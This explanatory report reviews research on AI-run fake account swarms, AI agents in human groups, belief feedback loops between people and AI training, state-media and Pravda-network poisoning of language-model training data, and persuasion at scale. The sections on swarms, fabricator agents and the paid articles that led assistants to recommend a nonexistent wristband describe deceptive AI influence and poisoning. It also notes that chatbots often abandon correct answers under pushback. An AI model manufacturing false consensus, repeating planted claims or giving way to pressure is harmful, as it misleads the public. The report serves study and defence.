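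## AI accounts and agents inside the crowd

Someone who consults a chatbot knows she is hearing from one machine, but if a program posts in her neighbourhood's online thread under ten human names, she may think she is hearing from ten neighbours. Agreement persuades people because each person who agrees seems to add independent evidence.

Suppose a resident gives a 20% probability to the claim that boiling removes lead, and takes each account for a neighbour whose private impression has an accuracy, q, of 0.75. Ten accounts that agree will make her practically certain. Now suppose she allows a 10% chance, s, that one operator runs all the accounts and would push the claim whether or not it was true. Hearing n accounts agree then multiplies her odds by:

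[s + (1 − s)qⁿ] ÷ [s + (1 − s)(1 − q)ⁿ]

| Accounts that agree | Her confidence if she never suspects an operator | Her confidence if she allows a 10% chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 37% |
| 3 | 87% | 51% |
| 5 | 98% | 44% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 27% |

If she suspects even a little that one operator controls the voices, ten of them persuade her less than three do. Ten honest neighbours with independent impressions would all endorse a true claim only about 6% of the time, whereas one operator's accounts always agree, so perfect agreement is a reason to suspect an operator. Real neighbours agree more often than this because they share evidence and copy one another. How far the voices persuade her still depends heavily on whether she realises they might have a single source.

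### Noticing a shared source

*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports four experiments in which people did not discount agreement that came from a single source. In one, participants read several news articles supporting a claim, such as that a new tax policy would help the economy. For some participants each article cited a different expert, and for others every article cited the same one. Both groups ended up equally confident in the claim.

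People are better at discounting repetition from a single source when it goes on for longer. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, showed 278 people a series of invented social media posts about genetically modified crops, each from a different news outlet. After the first three posts on one side, confidence had risen about equally whether the posts cited one expert or several. After that, it kept rising only among people who saw new experts. The researchers had excluded anyone who failed a memory check, partly on the experts' names, so the remaining participants had probably paid more attention than a typical reader. In an earlier study they cite, only 23% of people consistently gave more weight to independent experts.

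People can discount a repeated claim if they notice the same name behind it each time. One operator's accounts all have different names, which removes that clue.

### The argument about AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, Science, January 2026) argues that AI makes this kind of deception much cheaper and harder to spot. It defines a "malicious AI swarm" as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep the same identities over time, pursue a common aim in different voices, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision.

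Such a swarm could promote one claim in many separate communities and "like" its own posts. People in each community would see what looked like broad agreement, perhaps even across political divides, and adjust their opinions. Some would then repeat the claim, adding real people's posts to the fake ones. Schroeder and colleagues use the term "synthetic consensus" for cases where one operator's accounts create the appearance that many people agree.

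Some steps in the argument have already happened, while others are predictions.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| AI can change people's beliefs | Laboratory experiments |
| Election campaigns involve AI-generated fakes | Deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video) in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States in 2024 |
| Operators publish text for AI systems to absorb | Analysis of the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network |
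| One operator runs thousands of lasting, convincing personas | Projection from research on cooperating AI agents |
| A false majority changes what whole communities believe | Projection from research on social influence |
| Coordinated doubts about courts or elections make emergency rule acceptable | Projection of an extreme case |

Schroeder and colleagues call the routes to harm "conditional claims". They expect the damage to depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts, and note that people may protect themselves by moving to smaller communities or relying more on established news outlets.

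Some of the harms they describe don't require anyone to change their mind. A swarm could harass a journalist until she stops publishing. Once people know that many accounts are fake, they may dismiss real neighbours as bots. Some operators might welcome being caught, because exposure also spreads distrust.

### The Russian operation of 2016

Schroeder and colleagues also cite a case in which many false accounts seem to have achieved little. Before the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) measured who could have seen the posts by linking repeated surveys of 1,496 American users to the contents of their feeds.

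An estimated 32 million Americans had at least one of the Russian posts in their feeds. But 1% of users accounted for 70% of all exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, most of whom probably supported Donald Trump already, saw about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did.

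Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's views on issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or their vote. For all but one of 18 measures of attitudes, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. The study would therefore have detected an effect as large as the 0.36 from one openly persuasive conversation with an AI, but not one as small as the 0.034 from eight weeks of covert argument. The researchers also couldn't assign exposure at random, and they studied only Twitter, so their results don't cover email hacking or other platforms.

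Schroeder and colleagues use the operation as an example of how human labour limits such campaigns, a limit AI could remove. People had to write the posts and could test and revise them only slowly. But a shortage of posts doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The operation reached millions of people, but most saw very little of it, and Trump's supporters saw the most. Writing more posts more cheaply wouldn't necessarily put them in front of anyone else.

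By election day, 75% to 80% of exposures came through reposts, mostly by ordinary accounts that people had chosen to follow. The operation therefore depended on real users to spread its material. AI accounts could do better if they won more of those users' trust, but there is little direct evidence so far on whether they would.

### AI agents in a group that has to agree

Researchers have begun to put AI agents into groups of people to study their effects. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of 24 describe an abstract shape made of geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, every player met a random partner, and both wrote one sentence about the shape before seeing the other's. They earned money according to how similar the two sentences were. Players knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not how many.

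The researchers varied the number of agents, all copies of one language model. They measured agreement by the average similarity of the final descriptions, where 1 means identical.

| AI agents in the group | People | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.75 |
| 8 (33%) | 16 | 0.53 |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.73 |

A few agents seem to have helped people agree with one another. The groups with eight and 12 agents split between two ways of describing the shape. The group with 18 agreed, but on the agents' way of describing it. Its typical words were "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical", compared with "rabbit" and "sit" in the group with three agents. The six people in the group with 18 agents were less satisfied with the final description than the people in the group with three.

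Chen and colleagues give two reasons for the agents' influence. The agents' first descriptions were much more alike than people's, as one would expect from copies of one model, and the agents changed their wording less in the early rounds. A newcomer who met several agents would therefore keep hearing much the same description from apparently separate partners.

The main weakness is the small number of groups. The experiment had 127 human participants across eight conditions, exactly enough for one group of 24 in each, and the pattern of agreement rising, falling and rising again is based on five groups. The reported significance tests treat the players as separate observations, but players in the same group influenced one another for 40 rounds. In the Music Lab experiment, worlds that started out identical ended up with different hits, and groups like these could also differ by chance.

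The disruption at 33% has somewhat better support, because Chen and colleagues ran more groups with eight agents. When they told the agents to copy their partners more, agreement stayed about as low. When they told the agents to stick to their own wording, rather like a committed minority, agreement fell by a further 10%. But with a smaller, weaker model, agreement was 0.73, so the share of agents can't be all that matters.

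Describing a shape is also very different from holding a belief. As in the experiment on names for faces, players earned money only by matching their partners, so someone could still see a rabbit but write "asymmetrical triangles". The experiment is better evidence about how AI agents could influence a group's vocabulary, or what its members are willing to say, than about how the agents could change people's beliefs.

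### Several AI agents against one person

Other experiments have asked people for their opinions. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 94 people discuss two social issues with one, three or five AI agents. The arguments were the same in every condition, so the researchers could separate the effect of more voices from the effect of more information.

When the agents disagreed with a participant, three shifted the participant's opinion more than one did, but five did not. Song and colleagues suggest that some participants resisted five opponents because they felt the agents were trying to pressure them. The result also resembles the calculation in which the suspicious resident found three voices more convincing than five. But with only about 30 people in each condition, the difference between three and five agents could be due to chance.

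The share of participants who described feeling pressure to agree rose from 3% with one agent to 12% with three and 20% with five. One participant described the five agents as "kinda like mean girls but with AI". But participants didn't rate the agents' information as more useful evidence when there were more agents. Song and colleagues think people regard AI agents as drawing on the same underlying system, so they treat the agents' agreement as repetition. If people thought the agents were human, they would lose this reason to discount the agreement.

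In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) put 127 people into group chats with three AI agents. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one opposed her and two supported her. In the third, the two supporters changed sides one after the other.

On factual questions, people's opinions changed most when all three agents opposed them. But this measure counts any change, including change away from the agents' position. When the researchers took direction into account, the difference between facing three opponents and seeing the supporters change sides was only borderline significant (p = 0.052). The experiment also had no group without agents, so it can't show how much opinions would have changed without them.

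Participants' explanations suggest why the results were mixed. Some took the agents' points seriously and were persuaded. Others thought the agents sounded scripted, suspected coordinated pressure and became more committed to their original view. When the agents changed sides gradually, some participants grew more confident, as if evidence were building up, while others grew suspicious.

Agreement among AI systems may influence people more when they are looking for advice. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people one, three or five AI advisers for tasks such as predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each adviser was right 70% of the time. People decided more accurately with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further improvement. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting adviser reduced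 the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement left people confused.

The advisers in that experiment were simple prediction programs, all trained on the same 500 cases, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. The participants knew the advice came from AI and still gave it too much weight when it was nearly unanimous. This suggests that people don't always dismiss agreement among machines as repetition. The participants may have been swayed because the tasks had correct answers and they had little knowledge of their own, whereas people discussing social issues usually have some opinion to defend.

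### Bots on Reddit

All these participants knew they were in an experiment. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots on Reddit* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) tested a milder kind of influence on people who didn't know. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave Reddit users small symbolic awards from accounts that looked either human or openly automated. A short message praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. The study covered 2,442 cases, including a comparison group without awards.

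The awards did not make people post more, regardless of who seemed to have sent them. People who received a lottery award from a bot posted less over the next 12 hours than those who received nothing. That drop may be due to chance, because the researchers compared many groups without correcting for the number of comparisons. Recipients were clearly more likely to write back to an account that looked human.

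This is weak evidence about synthetic consensus because the accounts sent fixed messages instead of holding conversations, each recipient got only one award, and the researchers measured activity, not opinions. Still, the result shows that a friendly signal from a stranger doesn't automatically change what people do. A single false up-vote did influence the next viewer in the earlier experiment, but that viewer saw only a score and had no sender to wonder about.

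Oda and colleagues suspect that people have become warier as AI accounts have spread. Reddit has become less tolerant too. Six months into the study, without telling the researchers, it hid the posts of two of their "human" accounts from other users.

### Simulated campaigns

Researchers can't ethically release a thousand deceptive accounts into a real community as an experiment, so some simulate it, using language models for both the deceptive accounts and the community members. The results show what follows from the researchers' assumptions, but they can't show how real people would respond.

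In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave 200 simulated people opinions based on real Reddit users' histories. They then added 80 AI agents that argued against the majority for 50 rounds, and compared the outcome with a run without the agents.

| Topic | Majority view | Change in support for the agents' side (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
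| Capitalism | In favour | +33.2 |
| Brexit | Against | +21.5 |
| Abortion | In favour | +12.5 |
| Feminism | In favour | +0.5 |

The same number of agents had a very large effect on one topic and almost none on another. He and colleagues explain this by the strength of the original consensus, which they describe as weak on capitalism and strong on feminism. Their figures don't fit this explanation well, because in the runs without agents, 89% of the simulated people ended up in favour of capitalism and 80% in favour of feminism. The agents' effect may instead have differed because of what the language model learned about how people argue over each topic.

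The agents also made up 29% of all participants, a far larger presence than the Russian accounts had in American feeds in 2016. And simulated people may be easier to persuade than real ones, since chatbots often give up a correct answer when a user keeps disagreeing.

Another simulation produced much smaller changes. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) placed 10,000 simulated civilians on a social network with 1,000 AI operators. The operators tried to raise trust in Russia and support for eating insects and, in separate runs, to lower trust in public institutions. On a scale from 0 to 10, average opinion moved in the intended direction by 0.13 points on the first two subjects and 0.34 on the third, compared with matching runs without operators.

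The researchers' assumptions directly determine the result here. Whenever a civilian sees a relevant post, a language model rates how persuasive it is. A formula then multiplies that score by several other numbers, including the civilian's trust in the source and a rate of change that the researchers chose. Doubling that rate would double the effect of each post. The results were consistent across 13 pairs of runs, but that shows only that the simulation behaves consistently. Olejnik and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the article on AI swarms, state that they are not estimating real-world persuasion. They built the simulation mainly to make assumptions explicit and to let defenders trace how a campaign's posts reach people.

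### What is known about real operations

Of the real operations that Schroeder and colleagues discuss, the "Pravda" network is the clearest case of one aimed at AI systems. It publishes the same pro-Kremlin articles across hundreds of websites. The sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors, which suggests that the operators mainly want them to be found by programs that collect training text for language models. The network's influence depends on how much of this material chatbots absorb and repeat, so low traffic is a poor measure of it. Unlike AI accounts that pose as members of a crowd, this kind of operation reaches people through chatbots' answers.

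Schroeder and colleagues name the countries where deepfakes appeared during the 2024 elections, but give no figures on how many people saw the fakes or changed their minds. The chatbots that texted American voters in 2026 got few replies, but they approached voters one at a time, so their results don't show how people respond to a false majority.

There is much less evidence on AI-run personas than on the Russian operation of 2016. Eady and colleagues could study that operation because Twitter had identified the accounts and because they had already collected what their survey respondents could see. Nobody can study undetected accounts this way. The operations that come to light may also be the clumsiest, so a small measured reach among them leaves the reach of undetected operations unknown. Even an operation that can fool a platform still has to get real people to read its posts.

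## Errors that pass from people to AI systems and back

Text that hardly anyone reads can still influence people if an AI system learns from it. Language models learn mostly from text on the web. People read the models' answers and repeat parts of them in their own posts and articles, which developers then collect to train the next models.

An error can go round this loop many times. Suppose some residents post that boiling removes lead, and a chatbot trained on their posts repeats the claim. Other residents then post the chatbot's answer, so the next model learns from more pages that repeat the claim, although nobody has tested any water. The error can also return before a new model is trained, because many chatbots search the web before they answer and can find the new posts.

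### Adding an AI to repeated conversation

Acemoglu and colleagues study this loop by adding an AI aggregator to DeGroot averaging. The aggregator is an AI system that learns from a population's beliefs and feeds one synthesized answer back to it. Two equations describe what happens in each round:

AI's next answer = ρ × its current answer + (1 − ρ) × training average

person's next belief = (1 − β) × average of the beliefs she hears + β × AI's current answer

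Here ρ is the AI's inertia, which is low if the AI updates quickly, and β is how much the person relies on the AI. The training average weights each person's belief by their share of the training text, so people who post a lot count for more. The AI has no information of its own, and its first answer is the training average of everyone's starting beliefs.

Suppose 30% of residents are certain that boiling removes lead (a belief of 1) and the rest are certain that it doesn't (a belief of 0). Everyone listens equally to everyone. Without an AI, they would all settle on 0.3 after one round. That is also the average of their starting beliefs, which Acemoglu and colleagues use as the benchmark for good learning. But the 30% who believe the claim wrote 80% of the text the AI learned from, so its first answer is 0.8. With a reliance of 0.3 and an inertia of 0.1, beliefs then develop as follows:

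| Round | Residents' belief | AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.350 |
| 3 | 0.420 | 0.440 |
| 4 | 0.426 | 0.422 |
| In the long run | 0.425 | 0.425 |

In round 2, the residents move to 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.45. The AI, now learning from residents who all hold a belief of 0.3, moves to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35. In this example, the final belief is a weighted average of the two figures in round 1:

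final belief = [(1 − ρ) × 0.3 + β × 0.8] ÷ (1 − ρ + β) = 0.51 ÷ 1.2 = 0.425

The imbalance in who wrote the training text affected the AI only once, because after the first round all the residents believed the same thing. Its effect is permanent, though, because the residents and the AI keep learning from each other and get no new information that could correct them.

### What fast updating rules out

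Real towns contain groups whose members talk mostly to one another. Acemoglu and colleagues' main theorem therefore concerns a majority group, a minority group, and a developer who decides how much weight each group gets in the AI's training.

The theorem is about "robust" improvement. A choice of weights is robust if it brings the final belief closer to the benchmark than it would be without an AI, for every level of segregation within a given range and however much each group relies on the AI. The requirement is strict because developers don't know the level of segregation or reliance precisely and can't tune a model to one particular town.

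The theorem establishes a threshold for the AI's inertia. If the AI updates more slowly than this threshold, a range of training weights gives a robust improvement, but if it updates faster, almost none do (the set of such weights has measure zero). The proof assumes strong segregation. For example, if the majority is twice as large as the minority, the range of segregation levels must start above the point where ties within a group are four times as likely as ties between groups, and extend beyond 40 times. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary.

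This is because a segregated network already gives the majority too much influence. If the majority is twice as large and the groups hardly mix, each majority member also has about twice as many contacts as a minority member, so two thirds of the people have close to 80% of the influence. An AI that updates quickly learns from these skewed beliefs and passes them back to everyone, while a slower one gives more weight to earlier beliefs.

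Under the theorem, no choice of training weights for a fast AI can be relied on to make beliefs more accurate in every town, though a given choice may still help in some. Slower updating can also make beliefs less accurate. If the AI in the example had an inertia of 0.9 instead of 0.1, the residents would end up at 0.675, further from the benchmark, because the AI's skewed first answer would count for 75% of the final belief instead of 25%. Slow updating makes the original training weights matter more, which helps only if they were well chosen.

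If both groups rely on the AI equally and the majority, twice the size of the minority, supplies more than 80% of the training text, the AI always makes the final belief less accurate, and more so in more segregated towns. Favouring the minority can correct this, but it is difficult to do well. If people rely on the AI only a little, favouring the minority helps only at intermediate levels of segregation. With little segregation it overcorrects, and with a lot the groups hear too little from each other to limit the AI's effect.

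### One global AI or several local ones

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global AI with several local aggregators, such as local newspapers, professional bodies or specialised AI models. Suppose the town's nurses have first-hand knowledge of infections and its plumbers of pipes. A local aggregator for pipes learns only from the plumbers, who also rely on it more than the nurses do, and one for infections learns only from the nurses.

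In the model, these local aggregators make final beliefs about both subjects more accurate than they would be without any aggregator. Replacing them with one global AI makes beliefs about at least one subject less accurate. The global AI uses the same training weights for every subject, so giving plumbers more weight improves its answers about pipes but worsens those about infections.

Much of this advantage comes from the model's assumptions. Each local aggregator learns from the right people from the start, whereas a real one might learn about lead from the nurse who thinks boiling removes it. The global AI can't vary its weights by subject, but a real language model may learn to follow different sources on pipes and on infections, and would then behave more like a collection of local aggregators. The result therefore supports weighting sources by subject more strongly than it supports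 avoiding large models.

### When errors grow

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the final belief always lies between the lowest and highest starting beliefs, so the AI can change whose beliefs count most but can't create an error larger than the largest original error. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, ask when errors could grow without limit. They measure "distortion", how far beliefs are from the truth, among people (e) and in the AI (d). Distortion has a size but no direction, so one person's distortion can't cancel out another's.

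Without any filtering of the AI's output, distortion changes in each round as follows:

e(t+1) = (1 − δ) × [(1 − μ) × α × e(t) + μ × d(t)]

d(t+1) = γ × d(t) + (1 − γ) × e(t)

- **δ** is the share of distortion that people get rid of by checking or forgetting.
- **μ** is the share of people's information that comes from AI.
- **α** is how much distortion is multiplied as it passes between people, for example through resharing or a platform's ranking of posts.
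- **γ** is the share of the AI's training data that carries over from before.

To find out whether distortion fades, suppose that people and the AI start at the same level, x. After one round, the AI is still at x, but people are at (1 − δ)[(1 − μ)α + μ] times x. If that factor is below 1, people's distortion has fallen. The AI then learns from more accurate text, so its distortion falls too, which lowers people's further, and so on towards zero. If the factor is above 1, the same process pushes both upwards. Distortion therefore fades if and only if:

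(1 − δ)[(1 − μ)α + μ] < 1

This agrees with Bos and Bosi's own result. They calculate the minimum share of the AI's distortion that a regulator would have to filter out to keep the system stable:

minimum filter = 1 − [1 − α(1 − δ)(1 − μ)] ÷ [(1 − δ)μ]

Setting this to zero and rearranging gives (1 − δ)[(1 − μ)α + μ] = 1, the boundary of the condition above. The condition doesn't contain γ, so retraining the AI more often changes how quickly distortion grows or fades, but not which of the two happens.

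### Why more reliance on AI can steady the system

The expression in square brackets is a weighted average of α and 1. If α is 1 or less, the average is too, and checking brings the whole factor below 1. Distortion can therefore grow only if α is above 1, meaning that people amplify it, and only if they amplify it enough to outweigh their checking. When α is above 1, getting more information from AI brings the average closer to 1 and makes growth less likely. The table shows the factor when people remove 10% of distortion in each round.

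| Share of information from AI (μ) | Factor if α = 0.9 | Factor if α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 1.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

When α is 1.2, distortion grows without AI but fades once AI supplies more than about 44% of people's information. When α is 0.9, distortion fades with or without AI, though more slowly as people rely more on AI.

Bos and Bosi conclude nearly the opposite, that greater reliance on AI requires stronger filtering. They limit this claim to societies where distortion would fade without AI. But in those societies, the minimum filtering given by their formula is always negative, so no filtering is needed however much people rely on AI. Where distortion would grow without AI, the required filtering decreases as reliance increases. With an α of 1.2, for example, the minimum share of the AI's distortion that must be filtered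 out falls from 24% to 2% as reliance rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

The steadying effect depends on assuming that the AI averages old and new text without adding errors of its own, and that people amplify only what they hear from one another. If they amplified what they read from the AI just as much, the factor would be (1 − δ)α, and reliance on AI would make no difference. If each retraining added some new distortion, the shared error in an otherwise stable society would settle above zero, at a level that rose with reliance on AI.

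An extension of Bos and Bosi's model allows for the possibility that people check less when they use AI more. Suppose α is 1.2, and an increase in reliance from 0 to 0.5 lowers the share of distortion people remove from 20% to 5%. The factor then rises from 0.96 to 1.045, so AI makes a stable society unstable. Changes in people's checking habits may therefore matter more than how much AI they use. The equations are only an approximation for beliefs close to the truth, so they can show whether a small distortion starts to grow, but not how large it becomes.

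### How much of the web is written with AI

The two models describe what could happen if AI text fed back into training, and the web now contains a good deal of such text. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English-language websites from the Internet Archive. The share of newly published sites that an AI detector classified as written by AI or with its help rose from practically none before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 to about 35% by mid-2025.

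The share of all pages is lower, because many predate ChatGPT. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages in many languages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use to train models. After correcting for mistakes by AI-text detectors, they estimated that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. This share was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year, compared with 4.6 points between early 2023 and early 2025.

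AI text is less common on central websites, those that many other well-connected sites link to. Visokay and colleagues found it on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, and on 27.5% in the least central group. Small businesses, local organisations and personal sites account for most of the growth in AI text. Developers who favour well-connected sites when choosing training text would therefore collect a smaller share of AI text than the overall figure.

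Both studies include text that a person wrote and an AI only edited, so they overstate how many of the ideas came from AI. AI text also isn't necessarily false. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant relationship between the share of AI text in a month's new websites and the rate of factual errors in them.

### Losing variety

Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written sites were more alike in meaning than other sites. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between two AI-written sites was 0.070, compared with 0.053 between two others. The first figure is about a third higher, though both are small. Websites overall were also less varied in months with more AI text, but anything else that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 could produce the same pattern. People may also use AI more for certain kinds of page, such as marketing, which would look alike whoever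 wrote them. The researchers found no significant evidence that individual writing styles were disappearing, although 83% of the Americans they surveyed believed they were.

Less varied training text can make the next model's answers less varied. Suppose that 1% of posts about lead contain an unusual but correct explanation. A model learns to give it in 1% of its answers, and developers train the next model on 100 of the first model's answers. There is a 37% chance that none of them includes the explanation (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If none does, later models that learn only from earlier models' answers can never recover it.

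Researchers call this kind of deterioration "model collapse". Models trained repeatedly on AI output lose rare material first. If the original human text stays in the training data, models can still learn the explanation from it. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that adding AI text to human text, instead of replacing it, avoided the collapse. The web is closer to this case, since about three quarters of pages still show no sign of AI. Dolezal and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether models deteriorate in the same way when they learn from other companies' models.

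### How state media reach AI systems

Governments that control their media can influence AI systems without special effort, because so much of the available text reflects their views. The best evidence comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. They searched a public collection of training text and found that 1.64% of its Chinese-language documents matched material that the Chinese state had written or coordinated, about 41 times the share that matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched state material.

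Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving Llama 2, an open model, extra training on it. After only 6,400 documents, the model's answers to questions in Chinese about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The effect carried over to other languages. But these documents came all together at the end of the model's training, which probably gave them more influence than if they had been scattered through a much larger collection.

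Commercial models show a similar pattern. When they were asked about China's leaders or institutions in both Chinese and English, human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable in 75% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Other differences between languages could contribute to these results, but the results and the experiment together make it likely that controlled media already affect the answers people get.

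The effect could be largest in languages with little text online. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network seems to target AI systems on purpose. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model whose developers removed the network's sites from their training data. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing its own stories. Such an operator may not need its own websites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) argues that text placed on other people's pages can also end up in training data.

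Researchers disagree about how well this works. According to eNCA's *Russian disinformation 'infects' AI chatbots, researchers warn*, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots and found that they repeated the network's falsehoods more than 33% of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports an April 2025 test in which four chatbots gave 416 answers to 13 questions. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of those that cited one either described the claims as unverified or linked them to disinformation.

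*LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting a chatbot as having repeated a claim even when it had flagged the claim as disinformation. The study instead attributes the falsehoods that do get through to "data voids", where reliable outlets haven't covered a question and a chatbot that searches the web may find little except propaganda. Almost all the citations of Pravda sites came in answers to very specific questions of this kind.

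The two explanations are compatible, since an operator could deliberately fill a data void, or create one by inventing a story that no reliable outlet has had reason to mention. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial example from an investigation in which paid services published promotional articles about a smart wristband that didn't exist. Several AI assistants later recommended it as a top choice.

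Neither percentage measures how often ordinary users encounter these falsehoods, because both sets of researchers chose questions likely to produce them. A link to a Pravda site shows only that the chatbot found it in a search, not that the model absorbed its content during training. This matters because a developer can block a site from search results at once but may have to retrain a model to remove what it has learned. The chatbots in both tests are now old, but in July 2026 Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported for Euronews that chatbots including Gemini had cited a Russian outlet under EU sanctions, repeating claims that Ukraine was using dead soldiers' bodies in meat products.

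### False claims among AI agents

AI agents that search the web, remember what they find and publish text can complete the loop without people. Yu and colleagues simulated this with agents based on ten different models. The agents exchanged messages with their neighbours, kept private memories and searched a shared simulated web. A few "fabricators" had instructions to promote one of 540 invented claims. The other agents had no such instructions, but each one that accepted the claim published an article supporting it for others to find.

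Up to 96% of the other agents accepted the fabricators' claims. When the fabricators stopped sending messages and publishing, acceptance barely fell, because their articles and the agents' memories remained. Countermeasures reduced acceptance from 84.4% to 27.8% at best. Acceptance stayed high even when the other agents published nothing, so the fabricators' articles, the messages and the memories were enough without the other agents' own articles.

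Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how many peers have to accept a claim before an LLM agent does. They told agents that some of their ten peers had accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston. The likelihood of accepting the forecast stayed low until enough peers had accepted it, then rose steeply, as in a complex contagion. For a plausible forecast, three expert peers had as much effect as about nine unreliable ones. In networks of 30 agents, a forecast reached an average of 67% of agents in clustered networks and 43% in random ones.

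The researchers also added committed agents, who never stopped believing the forecast, then gradually removed them. Once all the other agents had accepted the forecast, they kept believing it after the last committed agent was gone. Each agent still saw its neighbours agreeing, although by then they were relying only on one another. Implausible forecasts took more pressure to establish than plausible ones, but they also persisted after that pressure was removed.

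Banerjee and Moghaddas tested only two small models, and the instructions gave the agents little reason for doubt. Peers who hadn't accepted the forecast were described as undecided, so no agent heard an objection. The results also depended heavily on the agents' assigned personalities. Credulous agents accepted even an implausible forecast from a single peer. Sceptical agents never accepted any forecast, however many of their peers did.

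## How easily a capable AI could shift opinion at scale

An AI that wins over most of the people it talks to still won't change a country's mind if hardly anyone talks to it. The number of people who end up with a new opinion depends on several factors multiplied together:

people convinced = people reached × share who engage × shift per person × share that lasts ÷ (1 − R)

The shift per person is the rise in the share of people who hold the opinion, so five percentage points counts as 0.05. R, the onward spread, is the average number of other people each new convert convinces. If R is 0.2, 1,000 converts convince 200 others, who convince 40, who convince 8, and so on. The total is 1,000 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + …) = 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1,250.

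In the eight-week field experiment, a chatbot's covert arguments shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. The table shows how much spread from person to person would add to that shift.

| R | Total shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |

An increase in R from 0.8 to 0.9 adds more converts than an increase from 0 to 0.8. The formula no longer works when R is 1 or above, because each round of converts is at least as large as the last and the opinion spreads until few people are left to convince. R also depends on how long a new opinion lasts, since someone who drops it after a week has little time to pass it on.

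### What happened when researchers advertised a chatbot

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* tested how many people would start a political conversation with an AI. Advertisements on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) had a conversation in which they wrote at least two statements.

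In their survey experiment, a conversation raised support for giving undocumented immigrants cheaper college tuition by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained a month later. The researchers then estimated the effect of showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults, roughly half the total. The last two rows of the table add onward spread from person to person to their estimate.

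| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| See the advertisement | 130 million |
| Have a conversation | 1.1 million |
| Change their view at first | 150,000 |
| Still hold the new view a month later | 57,000 |
| Total if R is 0.2 | 72,000 |
| Total if R is 0.9 | 575,000 |

Even with an R of 0.9, the campaign would change the views of less than half a percent of the people who saw the advertisement. The researchers count the 57,000 as votes, but someone who changes her mind about tuition might still vote the same way. They also suspect that people responded more readily because a university had placed the advertisement.

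A more capable AI might persuade more people, but persuading every participant instead of 13% would multiply the result by only about 8. Making every change of mind last the month would multiply it by 2.6, and getting everyone who saw the advertisement to talk to the chatbot would multiply it by 113.

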